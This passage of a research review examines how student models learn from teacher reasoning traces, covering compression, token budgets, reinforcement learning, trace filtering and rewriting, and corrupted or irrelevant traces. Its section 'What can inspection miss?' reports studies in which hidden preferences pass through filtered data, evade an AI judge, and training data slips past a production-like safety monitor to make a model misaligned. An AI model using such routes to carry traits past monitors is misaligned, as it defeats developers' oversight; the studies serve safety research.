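| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 39.0 | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.0 | 62.1 | 62.0 | 65.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 78.1 | 81.5 | 83.0 | 86.2 |

Students trained on full traces scored 7 to 14 points higher here than students trained on answers alone, and 9 to 18 points higher when gpt-oss was the teacher. Part of this gap arises at test time, because students trained on answers alone don't write out their reasoning before answering. They also have less text to learn from. With ordinary fine-tuning, the 9-billion-parameter answer-only student hit the length limit on 99.9% of questions and the Llama answer-only student stopped after two tokens, so their very low scores are a poor measure of what the answers taught them.

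The gap between full and compressed traces is smaller but consistent. Full traces won all 28 comparisons in the main experiment by 2.2 to 8.5 percentage points, across both teachers, all the students and both training methods. In the table, the better compressed version still gave the 9-billion-parameter student about 60% of the improvement that full traces gave over answers, and the smallest student 84%. A few short paragraphs therefore seem to give a small student most of the benefit of a full trace.

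Content mattered as well as length. The researchers also cut the Qwen traces to the length of Ministral's compressed versions and attached the correct answer. The smallest student, when trained with LoRA, and the Llama student, with either training method, learned substantially less from these shortened traces than from the compressed ones. The 9- and 20-billion-parameter students did about as well with either kind, but after training on the shortened traces they wrote longer traces at test time, and they never matched the students trained on full traces.

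Compression removed some factual knowledge. For the three larger students under ordinary fine-tuning with the Qwen teacher, the advantage of full traces was largest in medicine, at 4.7 to 8.5 points, and smallest in science, at 1.4 to 4.0. Griot and colleagues suggest that medical traces are dense with drug names, doses and reasons not to give a treatment, so a compressor can safely drop little from them. Hsieh and colleagues similarly argue that a rationale contains task knowledge. A benefit from longer traces therefore need not come from seeing the teacher reflect or correct itself.

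Compression cut training tokens to 12% to 30% of the original, made training 2.0 to 7.6 times faster, and made the students' traces 3 to 19 times shorter at test time. A developer who serves millions of users might well accept a loss of three to five points in return.

The experiment probably overstates the loss somewhat. Every student made one pass through its data, so those with compressed traces received far less training. A developer with a fixed budget could have given them several times as many questions. The researchers also didn't check that the compressed traces still led to the right answer. About 90% of the Qwen traces came from two sets of multiple-choice questions, one in medicine and one in algebra, so the results may not apply to long proofs or programming projects.

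### Why the budget decides who wins

In one subject, mathematics, compressed traces did better than full ones. The Llama student trained with LoRA scored 45.8% after learning from full Qwen traces, and 58.1% and 54.6% after learning from the two compressed versions. Ordinary fine-tuning produced a smaller gap in the same direction. The researchers had capped each response at 8,192 tokens. Depending on the training method, the full-trace student hit this limit before finishing its answer on 6% to 15% of all test questions, with these failures concentrated among long calculations. The students trained on compressed traces hit it on 1% or fewer.

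This probably explains OpenAI's result. Students copy the length of their training traces as well as the reasoning, so a student trained on exact traces tends to write at length. When the budget is small, that student may use it up before reaching an answer, while a student trained on summaries has already finished. With a larger budget, the longer reasoning begins to help. If this is right, a full trace mainly teaches the student to use a large budget, and a test with a small budget will miss most of the benefit.

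### Can a trace be too long for a small student?

In a 2025 experiment, students with about 3 billion parameters or fewer did not benefit consistently from long traces and often did better with short ones, while larger students could make use of the long ones. The researchers had fine-tuned students of various sizes on traces for 7,500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. They called this difference the small model learnability gap.

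*Compress-Distill* appears to contradict this, since even its 0.8-billion-parameter student did best with full traces. Griot and colleagues report that, with LoRA training, the advantage of full traces was smallest for this student, and they suggest that a small model has limited capacity to imitate long deliberation. But that pattern holds only for the Qwen teacher. With gpt-oss traces, the smallest student lost about 6 points to compression, more than the 9-billion-parameter student did.

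A comparison of the two teachers fits the learnability gap better. Both answered almost the same number of questions correctly, but the gpt-oss traces were about half as long. When the LoRA students trained on full traces, switching from Qwen to gpt-oss raised the smallest student's accuracy from 52.8% to 56.9% and the Llama student's from 65.7% to 70.4%. The 9-billion-parameter student's accuracy barely changed, from 86.2% to 86.6%. The weaker students gained from a teacher that reasons more briefly, even though they lost accuracy when another model shortened that teacher's traces further. The teachers also differ in style, and the weaker students hit the length limit more often with Qwen's traces, so length itself may explain only part of the gain.

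The two findings can both hold because "short" meant different things. The short traces in the 2025 experiment were complete worked solutions. The compressed traces were longer traces cut to 9% to 21% of their original length, and some had lost intermediate calculations. A small student may do best with a complete solution that is no longer than necessary. Developers can try to edit traces to suit the student.

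The amount of data probably matters as well. A small student trained on only 7,500 problems has little opportunity to learn long reasoning. Griot and colleagues used almost forty times as many examples, and DeepSeek gave its 1.5-billion-parameter student more still. That student's strong mathematics scores would be hard to explain if models of that size could not learn from long traces, although its specialised starting model may also have helped.

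For large models, the case for long reasoning looks stronger, but the evidence is less clear. *When Does Reasoning Matter?* (2025) points to systems such as o1, which appear to exceed the level at which models with ordinary instruction training plateau. It also notes that such results do not separate the effect of reasoning from the effects of model size and of training and inference budgets. *Compress-Distill* compares students of several sizes, but those given full traces also received far more training text, and its largest student has 20 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model.

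### Does later reinforcement learning erase the advantage?

Developers rarely stop after SFT, so a lead that disappears during RL matters little to them. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* tested whether the lead from full traces lasts, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. One copy trained on a teacher's full mathematics traces, and another trained on approximate traces that a weak model had reconstructed from summaries and answers. After SFT, the copy with reconstructed traces scored lower. After RL, the two scored essentially the same on the harder benchmarks, and both were clearly ahead of a copy that had gone through RL without distillation.

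The explanation has to do with what RL needs from its starting model. If a student solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a student trained on full traces solves a hard problem 5% of the time, and one trained on reconstructed traces solves it 2% of the time. In a group of 16 attempts, the size DeepSeek used, the first student has a 56% chance of at least one success and the second has a 28% chance. Both will regularly produce a correct attempt for RL to reinforce, so with enough training both may learn to solve the problem reliably.

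*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* reports that distillation did more than RL to raise the share of problems a model could solve within many attempts, while RL did more to raise its accuracy on a single attempt. SFT heavily penalises a student for giving a low probability to anything the teacher wrote, so the student spreads its probability over more approaches, including some that fail. RL then shifts that probability towards the approaches that succeed. The training text therefore only has to get the student to produce a correct solution occasionally, and an approximate trace can often do that.

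The text can be approximate only up to a point. The same researchers trained a 0.5-billion-parameter student on deliberately degraded traces from a teacher. RL almost closed the gap when the degradation was low or moderate, but when it was heavy, the student never caught up.

These results cover small student models and mathematics. The researchers' main comparison leaves out one of their three benchmarks, GSM8K, an easier set of school problems on which students trained on the reconstructed text sometimes forgot more of what they already knew. OpenAI's study, on a different subject, found that some of the advantage survives, although RL reversed the order at lower budgets. If O'Shei is right that the RL was light, a longer run might have closed the remaining gap. It might also have widened it, because long RL runs usually give models more practice at using a large budget.

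The full trace's advantage over a summary is therefore narrower after RL than after SFT, and it appears when the model has a large token budget. This case still matters because developers use large budgets for the hardest problems. On easier problems, or when answers must use few tokens, a good summary can serve a student as well as the full trace or better. Having no trace at all is a much greater disadvantage, and RL did not make up for it in the 3-billion-parameter student.

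## Does filtering and editing traces improve what students learn?

The second claim of the surplus argument is that people can improve a trace because they can read it. Developers do several things to traces before training on them, however, and some of these need no reader at all:

| Operation | What it requires | Would it work on illegible traces? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the final answer | A known answer, or tests for a program | Yes |
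| Filtering by format | Simple properties of the text, such as length or language | Yes, though it may discard most of them |
| Judging the steps | A reader, human or model, who can follow the reasoning | No |
| Rewriting | A reader who can follow the reasoning and put it better | No |

If the answer checks and format filters accounted for all of the improvement in what students learn, a developer with illegible traces could prepare training data almost as well as one with readable traces, and the second claim would add little to the argument.

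### Answer checks and format filters

In *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2026) report more than 1,000 controlled experiments they ran for OpenThoughts, a project that builds public training sets for reasoning models. In each experiment they changed one step in building the training set, produced 31,600 examples, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them and averaged its scores on eight benchmarks. R1 generated the traces, except in experiments that tested different teachers.

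To test a filter, they generated 63,200 answers, applied the filter and drew 31,600 examples from what remained. The fair comparison is with a student trained on a random half of the answers, because it saw the same amount of data. The table gives the change in the student's average score, in percentage points, for separate experiments on mathematics, code and science questions:

| Choice | Compared with | Mathematics | Code | Science |
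|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best method of selecting questions | Random questions | +6.7 | +3.3 | +2.1 |
| QwQ-32B as teacher | R1 as teacher | +3.6 | +1.9 | +3.2 |
| 16 answers per question | 1 answer per question | −1.6 | +1.5 | +1.2 |
| All 63,200 answers | Random half | +0.3 | +2.4 | +1.8 |
| Answers that GPT-4o-mini judged correct | Random half | −1.6 | +0.9 | −0.9 |
| Answers that agree with the majority | Random half | −0.6 | +1.5 | −0.8 |
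| Answers without non-English text | Random half | −0.5 | +0.8 | +0.9 |
| Answers without very long paragraphs | Random half | −3.6 | −9.5 | −0.6 |

Each average has a standard error of about half a point, so differences of around one point may be noise. No filter beat random discarding in all three subjects, and none clearly beat keeping everything. One reason may be that GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model than R1, judged R1's solutions without a reference answer, so many of its verdicts were probably wrong.

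The last two rows resemble the filters that DeepSeek applied to its 800,000-sample set. Removing non-English text made little difference, but removing answers with paragraphs of more than 750 words substantially hurt performance on code questions, perhaps because long unbroken passages occur mostly in long answers to hard problems. DeepSeek does not give its paragraph-length cutoff, so its filter may have done less harm.

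OpenThoughts therefore left answer filtering out of its final recipe. OpenThinker3-7B, trained on 1.2 million examples without answer filtering, averaged 55.3% on 12 benchmarks, compared with 42.9% for DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student. More data and a better teacher probably explain much of that lead, but a training set can evidently be strong without answer checks.

The larger gains came from decisions that don't require reading traces. The best source of programming questions beat the worst by 17.2 points. Within a source, it helped to keep the questions that GPT-4o-mini rated hardest, or those to which another model gave the longest responses.

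The choice of teacher also mattered. Students learned more from QwQ-32B than from R1, even though R1 scores 8 points higher on GPQA Diamond and 23 points higher on JEEBench, a set of problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Both are among the three models whose traces are often illegible, so illegible traces did not stop a model from being a useful teacher. In a smaller test on a set of mathematics questions called s1K, a student trained on R1's traces scored 95.4% on MATH-500, and one trained on Claude 3.7's traces scored 87.0%. Claude models write more legibly, but the two teachers also differ in other ways, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of legibility.

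Having the teacher answer the same questions repeatedly was an easy substitute for finding new ones. With 31,600 examples in each training set, a student trained on 16 answers to each of about 2,000 questions did about as well as one trained on a single answer to each of 31,600 questions. The final OpenThoughts set uses 16 answers to each of roughly 75,000 questions.

### Why can discarding wrong traces fail to help?

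Unit tests for code are a stricter check. Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCodeReasoning*, ran them on 445,618 solutions that R1 had written to contest problems. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the whole set, on the solutions that passed, and on an equal number that failed. The scores are in percent:

| Training set | Samples | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
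| All solutions | 445,618 | 54.1 | 16.6 |
| Solutions that passed | 151,251 | 47.0 | 15.3 |
| Solutions that failed | 151,251 | 52.3 | 15.5 |

The student trained on incorrect solutions beat the student trained on correct ones by 5.3 points on LiveCodeBench, but by only 0.2 on CodeContests. Ahmad and colleagues found that the incorrect solutions came from harder problems, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of correctness from that of difficulty. Doing so would require training one student on a correct solution to each problem and another on an incorrect solution to the same problem. The student trained on the full set beat the one trained on only correct solutions by 7.1 points, but this is also hard to interpret because the full set is three times as large.

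Filtering out wrong answers makes a dataset easier, because the teacher fails more often on hard problems. Suppose a teacher attempts 1,000 easy problems and 1,000 hard ones, and solves 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. The filter keeps 900 easy solutions and 200 hard ones, so the share of hard problems falls from 50% to 18%. OpenThoughts found that students learn the most from hard questions, so losing them can cancel the benefit of removing wrong answers.

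Much of a failed trace may also be sound. A solution that overlooks one special case fails its tests, but most of the trace may still show the student how to interpret the problem, compare algorithms and work through an example.

Checkers also make mistakes. For an earlier OpenThoughts dataset, Guha and colleagues used a program that compares expressions, instead of a model, to judge mathematics answers. The set shrank from 114,000 examples to 83,000, and the student's score on MATH-500 fell from 89.0% to 82.2%. Removing proof questions, which a program that compares numbers can't mark, lowered another student's average from 41.9% to 39.4%. A strict check can therefore skew a dataset towards questions the checker can mark.

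The effect may depend on the size of the student. On the same earlier dataset, verification lowered the average score of a 7-billion-parameter student from 45.0% to 41.9% but raised that of a 32-billion-parameter student from 62.1% to 64.5%. One comparison at each size is weak evidence, but most filtering experiments used small students, so their results may not apply to large ones.

### Checking the steps

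An answer check cannot detect bad reasoning that leads to a correct answer. For example, the trace "7 + 8 = 14, write 5, carry 1. 4 + 3 + 1 = 8" for 47 + 38 passes because it leads to 85, although 7 + 8 is not 14 and writing 5 does not follow from 14. Someone who checked each step would notice both errors.

Evidence that checking steps produces better students is mostly observational. In 2026, NVIDIA ran a contest in which more than 5,000 people adapted the same 30-billion-parameter model to puzzles with a hidden rule. Contestants could submit only LoRA adapters, and their models couldn't use outside programs during the final test, so teams focused on training data. The winning entry used a solver program to write worked traces for synthetic problems and trained the model on them with SFT. NVIDIA reports that the strongest teams checked whether such traces worked and repaired or rejected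 the flawed ones. Their audits found traces that reached the right answer for the wrong reason, skipped the search for a solution or contained a hidden contradiction.

NVIDIA concludes that developers should audit intermediate steps as well as final answers. The advice is sensible, but the contest did not test it. The leading teams also built better solvers, tuned their training and shortened their notation to fit a token limit, and NVIDIA does not compare entries that differed only in whether someone had checked the steps.

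Programs also did much of the checking. A program can replay a step only if the step has an exact meaning, and a person has to define that meaning when designing the format. The format need not be easy to read. Several top entries replaced long strings of ones and zeros with compact hexadecimal codes, which most people would find harder to follow. These teams relied on reasoning in a form they had specified themselves, which is difficult to arrange outside puzzles, mathematics and code.

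### Rewriting traces for a particular student

The best evidence for editing comes from REDIST, a method that Li, Shi and colleagues published in October 2026 in *Beyond the Answer*. They used questions that a model must answer from supplied documents, some of which are irrelevant. A typical question requires connecting several facts, such as who directed a film and the director's nationality.

REDIST starts from the student's own attempts and proceeds in four steps:

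1. The student writes four drafts for each question. A frozen copy of the student scores each draft by how probable it makes the correct answer. REDIST keeps the highest-scoring draft, giving preference to drafts that ended correctly.
2. A second model rewrites the draft. If the draft reached the correct answer, this model removes unsupported statements and makes the connections between facts explicit. If the draft failed, the model also receives the correct answer and repairs the reasoning to fit the documents.
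3. The frozen copy of the student reads the question, the documents and each candidate trace. REDIST discards candidates from which the copy can't recover the answer and picks the one that makes the answer most probable.
4. The student trains on the chosen trace and the correct answer, with some extra weight on the answer so that its few tokens are not swamped by the trace.

The next table shows the percentage of questions that Qwen3-8B answered exactly right. All training questions came from MuSiQue, so the other two benchmarks test whether the student can apply what it learned to new kinds of questions.

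| Training | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 51.6 | 50.3 |
| Answers alone | 56.2 | 47.9 | 49.7 |
| Student's original correct traces | 42.6 | 52.1 | 51.2 |
| Student's best drafts, unedited | 55.2 | 57.7 | 55.0 |
| Traces rewritten without seeing the draft | 55.4 | 48.3 | 57.0 |
| Full REDIST | 58.4 | 68.6 | 63.3 |

Training on answers alone raised the MuSiQue score by 22 points but slightly lowered the other two. The student's score on QuALITY, a reading test with long documents, fell by 10 points. Training on the original traces raised the MuSiQue score by less but did not lower the other scores. This refines the first claim of the surplus argument, since training on traces can improve the student less on the training task than training on answers does, while preserving more of its general ability.

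Choosing better drafts, without editing them, accounts for much of the improvement over original traces. The full method added another 3.2 points on MuSiQue, 10.9 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 8.3 on HotpotQA. Each score comes from 1,000 questions, so the margin of error is about 3 points. The MuSiQue gain could therefore be chance, but the other two are too large for that. REDIST also beat both answer-only and original-trace training on MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA for three other students from the Qwen and Gemma families.

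The fifth row is the most relevant to readability. In that version, the rewriting model was given the question and the documents but not the student's draft, so it had to write a new derivation. The student's score on 2WikiMultiHopQA dropped by 20.3 points, to below that of the untrained model. A rewriting model given an incomprehensible draft would be in a similar position, because it couldn't use the draft. The draft may also have helped by keeping the rewrite close to the student's own style, a benefit that would come more from familiarity than from understanding.

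These results support the second claim, though the reader was a model. No person had to read the traces, but the rewriting model had to follow each draft closely enough to compare it with the documents. This is close to the "capability lever" that the commenter on *13 Arguments* imagined. However, the main comparisons are between whole training recipes, and the tasks are questions about documents. The results don't show that rewriting would help as much with long mathematical or programming traces.

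It is also hard to tell in advance which model will be a good editor. Li, Shi and colleagues tried a Gemma model that repaired slightly more failed drafts than the Qwen model they had used (62.2% against 61.8%), but the student trained on Gemma's rewrites scored 62.4% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 6.2 points lower than the one trained on Qwen's. Crude edits can do much more harm. When Guha and colleagues removed phrases such as "wait" and "but wait" from traces to eliminate self-reflection, the average trace shrank from about 11,600 tokens to 330, and the student's average score fell from 51.4% to 26.3%. Because the edit removed 97% of the text, the result is weak evidence about self-reflection in particular, but it is a reason to be wary of automatic rules that edit the wording without regard to the reasoning.

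### Can the student continue a correct trace?

A developer who wants to edit traces needs to know which ones to edit. In September 2026, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, proposed a test called prefix recovery. They show the student the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a correct solution and let it write the rest four times from each point. The recovery score is the share of the 12 attempts that reach the right answer:

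$$R_s(y) = \frac{1}{12}\sum_{f \in \{0.25,\,0.5,\,0.75\}}\;\sum_{k=1}^{4} V_{f,k}$$

Here $s$ is the student, $y$ is the solution, and $V_{f,k}$ is 1 if attempt $k$ from starting point $f$ succeeds and 0 otherwise. If a student succeeds once from the first point, twice from the second and four times from the third, its score is 7/12, or 58%.

The researchers used 1,000 correct solutions, half "fragile" and half "robust" for the smallest student, which had 0.6 billion parameters. That student completed 48% of its attempts on fragile solutions and 94% on robust ones, while a student with 4 billion parameters completed 85% and 99%. For the smallest student, the gap between the groups was 66 points when it saw a quarter of the solution and 23 points when it saw three quarters, so most of the difficulty lay in steps well before the end. Because the researchers deliberately balanced the two groups,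 we can't use the averages to estimate what share of a teacher's traces would be fragile in practice.

The result helps explain why a solution's correctness is a poor guide to how well it teaches. A small student may be unable to use a valid solution, much as small students sometimes learned less from long traces than from short ones. Li, Guo and colleagues suggest rewriting fragile solutions or breaking them into smaller steps, but they didn't try this.

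They did try a remedy without editing the text, which was to train the student to match the teacher's output probabilities, as Mistral did with its smallest model. On a set of hard problems, this beat ordinary SFT by 15.8 points for fragile solutions and by 8.8 points for stable ones. A developer with access to the teacher's probabilities can therefore overcome some of the difficulty without an editor.

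A developer could also use prefix recovery to rank illegible traces, because it requires only a student and an answer check. REDIST's selection step works in a similar way. Developers need to understand the text only when they want to repair a trace that the student cannot use.

### What can inspection miss?

A developer who reads traces can correct only what is visible in the text. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues found that a teacher can pass on traits through data that seems unrelated to them. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment, in which researchers instruct a teacher to love owls and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They discard any output containing anything but numbers, then fine-tune a student on the rest. The student often names the owl as its favourite animal, although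 the fine-tuning data included neither the instruction nor the word "owl".

Cloud and colleagues reported that the teacher's preference for owls passes to the student only if the two share a base model, meaning that both started from the same pretrained parameters. According to their theory, any change that gives the teacher this preference also slightly shifts the numbers it writes. When a student with the same starting parameters learns to imitate those numbers, training moves its parameters in a similar direction to the teacher's, so the student acquires the preference too.

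Later work has loosened this condition but not removed it. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found transfer between small models with different starting parameters, training data, sizes and designs, but it was usually much weaker. Among Pythia students that ended up with a stronger preference than any control student, the median increase in the probability of naming the animal was 35.3 points when teacher and student were the same model, and 0.8 points when their starting parameters and the order of their training data both differed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.

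Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it vanished when they fine-tuned all of a model's parameters, and usually faded when the system prompt at test time differed from the one in training. Feng and colleagues confirmed part of this. After training on 25,800 sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats, a fully fine-tuned student named the cat 3% of the time, while a student with the smallest LoRA adapter did so 87% of the time. But they found that full fine-tuning can transmit a preference if the student is trained on far more data, and Tang and colleagues observed this in a small model. Calling the effect an artifact is therefore too strong, though it depends heavily on how developers train the student.

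DeepSeek's R1 shared a base with the model that wrote its traces, so hidden traits could in principle have passed between them. The six smaller students had other bases and were much less exposed. A company that repeatedly trains new versions of one base model on the output of older versions therefore has more reason to worry than one that distils from a rival's model.

Useful skills can also pass from teacher to student this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers trained a teacher to count letters and then had it answer 11,000 ordinary instructions. After training on those answers, a student with the same base model got better at counting letters, while a control student trained on the original model's answers stayed at 26.6%. A student with a different base, Nvidia's Nemotron, scored 9.5%, about the same as its own control. When teacher and student share a base, some of what the student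 gains may therefore come from patterns that no editor could see or improve.

In other cases, inspection misses clues that a more careful reader could find. In experiments on a related effect called phantom transfer, a teacher with a hidden preference answered ordinary instructions, and an AI judge removed every answer in which it saw signs of that preference. Students trained on the remaining answers still acquired the preference, even when they came from a different model family. According to Feng and colleagues, follow-up work found that the filtered answers still contained subtle signs of the preference, which people and AI judges could often identify when they read the answers.

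Safety screens have a similar weakness. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026) that training data can pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production and still make a small research model misaligned, so that it behaves in ways its developers would not want. The monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences, and the researchers set out to defeat it, so their result does not measure how often ordinary traces would have this effect. But it does mean that developers need to test the trained student as well as screen the traces.

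## Must a trace make sense to a person for a student to learn from it?

The third claim of the surplus argument is that a trace is useful as training data because people can read it. If this is false, readable traces make better training data only because people can edit them. *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes reasoning tokens, the sequence that a model generates and computes with, from reasoning text, the same sequence as a reader understands it in English. A student trains on the tokens. To test whether the text also matters, researchers have trained students on traces that are tiring to read, contain false statements, belong to a different problem or present their steps in the wrong order.

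### Do students learn best from the traces people prefer?

Bhambri and colleagues tested this with CoTemp QA, a set of questions about events that overlap in time. Each question comes with a list of dated facts, and a typical one asks which other employer someone had while working at a certain university. From a training set of 3,798 questions, the researchers prepared four kinds of trace:

- R1's own traces, if they reached the right answer
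- summaries of R1's traces in under 100 words, written by GPT-4o-mini
- explanations of the answer, which GPT-4o-mini wrote after seeing R1's trace
- short traces from a program, which name the relation between the two events and quote the relevant fact

They fine-tuned four students of 1 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama family and two from the Qwen family. They also recruited 100 people and showed each person five examples of one kind of trace. The table gives some of the ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. A high score is good in the first two columns and bad in the third.

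| Kind of trace | "I could follow each step" | Helped explain the answer | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1's traces | 3.46 | 3.31 | 4.65 |
| Summaries | 4.54 | 4.53 | 2.87 |
| Explanations | 4.28 | 4.29 | 2.92 |
| Program's traces | 4.84 | 4.86 | 2.31 |

R1's traces received the worst ratings but produced the most accurate student in three of four cases, all but Qwen3-8B. The program's traces received the best ratings, but students learned less from them than from the summaries or explanations.

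People's preferences are therefore a poor guide to what a student will learn from, but this doesn't prove that readability is irrelevant. R1's ratings are above the midpoint of the scale, so people found its traces tiring rather than incomprehensible. The four kinds of trace also differ in length and content. The program's traces are two short sentences, while R1's contain much more working, and the earlier compression experiments found that students usually learn more from fuller traces. Long traces are also harder to read, so length could explain both the students' scores and the ratings, even if readability had no effect on learning.

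### Does a false trace harm the student?

A second experiment kept the format of the trace fixed and varied whether it was correct. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) used a program to write a correct and an incorrect trace for each question, both followed by the right answer.

In one example, the question is where Morus Hasratyan worked while also working for Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. The correct trace labels the relation as "during" and quotes the fact that Hasratyan worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. An incorrect trace gives the wrong relation and quotes an irrelevant fact, such as a job in Lisbon that ended in 1960, but the training example still gives the museum as the answer.

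The researchers also used MARCO, which pairs real search queries with passages from the web, and bAbI, a set of simple reading puzzles. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after fine-tuning:

| Dataset and student | Answers alone | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
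| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Students trained on correct traces did better in four of the seven comparisons, by up to 8 points, and students trained on incorrect traces did better in three, by up to 11. Bhambri and colleagues are right that a correct trace does not reliably produce a better student. But on CoTemp QA and bAbI, students trained on correct traces did worse than students trained on answers alone, so these tasks are poor tests of what makes a trace useful.

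The students' own output supports the same conclusion. The paper reports that correct traces led to correct answers on only 28% of test problems. As worded, this is a share of all test problems, so it is low partly because the students often wrote incorrect traces. The results on bAbI are more informative. After training on correct traces, a student gave the right answer with a wrong trace on 71.5% of the questions, and got both right on only 22.6%. It probably worked out most answers directly from the question, with little help from its trace.

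### Traces from a different maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) chose a task that did require traces, at least for a small model. Their students had to find a path through a 30-by-30 maze. The traces came from A\*, a standard search algorithm that repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest sum of distance travelled so far and estimated distance to the goal. Each line of a trace records one operation, such as adding a cell to the list of candidates. Because every line has an exact meaning, a program can replay a trace and find any invalid step.

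The researchers trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. One model saw only the mazes and their correct paths, and another also saw the A\* traces. A third saw "swapped" data, in which each maze was followed by a different maze's trace and then its own correct path. In a smaller follow-up, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained language model, on 50,000 mazes with traces written in English. The table shows the percentage of mazes solved. The training mazes had no loops, so the caves, which have open chambers and looping corridors, test whether a student can solve a kind of maze it wasn't trained on.

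| Student | Training | Same kind of maze | Mazes with long corridors | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | Paths alone | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| From scratch | Correct traces | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
| From scratch | Swapped traces | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Paths alone | 99.7 | 78.2 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Correct traces | 100.0 | 99.3 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Swapped traces | 98.0 | 76.6 | 38.1 |

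For the models trained from scratch, swapped, irrelevant traces worked as well as correct ones, and both worked far better than no traces. When the training mazes were cave-like instead, the model with swapped traces scored 89.1% on new mazes of the same kind, and the one with correct traces scored 56.2%. The model with swapped traces stayed ahead after further training by RL. On the original kind of maze, it reached 99.5%, although none of the traces it wrote was valid, and the model with correct traces reached 89.6%.

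Accuracy fell when only some of the traces were swapped for irrelevant ones, and recovered when all of them were. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that consistency matters more than correctness. One possible explanation is that a student trained only on irrelevant traces learns to ignore them when it writes the path, while a student trained on a mixture cannot separate the useful traces from the irrelevant ones.

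This doesn't explain why irrelevant traces beat paths alone by 73 points. Writing a trace gives the model more computation before it outputs a path. A swapped trace is also a valid search of a different maze, so it may teach the student how cells, neighbours and distances fit together. A person who knew the notation could still follow it, so the experiment removes the trace's relevance to the problem but leaves it readable.

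The result changed with Qwen3-8B. Correct traces raised the score on mazes with long corridors from 78.2% to 99.3%, but lowered it on caves. The student trained with swapped traces did no better than the one trained on paths alone on four of the five kinds of maze in the test, and on the fifth, both students solved fewer than 1%. Valmeekam and colleagues consider this broadly consistent with their main result, because the student with swapped traces still did much better than the untrained model. But so did the student trained on paths alone, so the improvement came from the paths. The irrelevant traces were therefore useless or harmful in a pretrained model, the kind developers distil into.

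### Wrong numbers against scrambled steps

The maze experiment replaced whole traces, whereas Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, damaged the contents of existing ones. They used a larger student and ordinary mathematics problems. They collected 4,618 correct traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, made several damaged versions of the set, and trained a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. They then averaged each copy's scores on four mathematics benchmarks.

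The table applies the main kinds of damage to an invented trace for 47 + 38, in which the model makes a mistake and corrects it. The scores, in percent, are from the real experiment:

| Training traces | What happens to the example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 56.7 |
| Undamaged | Units: 7 + 8 = 15, write 5, carry 1. Tens: 4 + 3 = 7, giving 75. Wait, I left out the carry: 7 + 1 = 8, giving 85. | 66.3 |
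| Wrong final answers | Units: 7 + 8 = 15, write 5, carry 1. Tens: 4 + 3 = 7, giving 75. | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits made random | Units: 3 + 8 = 42, write 0, carry 6. Tens: 9 + 3 = 1, giving 25. Wait, I left out the carry: 7 + 5 = 0, giving 81. | 62.0 |
| All steps shuffled | Wait, I left out the carry: 7 + 1 = 8, giving 85. Units: 7 + 8 = 15, write 5, carry 1. Tens: 4 + 3 = 7, giving 75. | 56.1 |
| 67% of steps deleted | Wait, I left out the carry: 7 + 1 = 8, giving 85. | 53.5 |
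| 67% of steps replaced with steps from other traces | Case 2: n is odd. Tens: 4 + 3 = 7, giving 75. Alternatively, use similar triangles. | 52.0 |

The version with random digits keeps the order of the work (units, then tens, then a correction that refers to an earlier omission), so the student can still learn when to check its work and what to do next. A teacher would probably give this version the lowest mark, since almost every sum in it is wrong. In the shuffled version, every sum is right, but the correction comes before the mistake, so SFT makes "Wait" more probable at a point where there is nothing to correct. After training on shuffled traces, the student began more than 92% of its responses with a word like "Wait". After training on traces with inserted steps, it wrote "Case 2" without a "Case 1" and referred to earlier approaches that it had never described.

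Shuffling and deletion had these effects even though Li and colleagues left the worked solution after each trace intact. When they deleted all the reasoning and kept only that solution, the student's average score fell to 49.5%, below its score before training. Shorter responses may explain part of the loss from deletion, but not the loss from shuffling, which left responses long.

*Why are random digits so harmless?* Suppose that a share $q$ of the digits is replaced, and that each replacement is equally likely to be any digit from 0 to 9. The right digit then appears in a given position with probability

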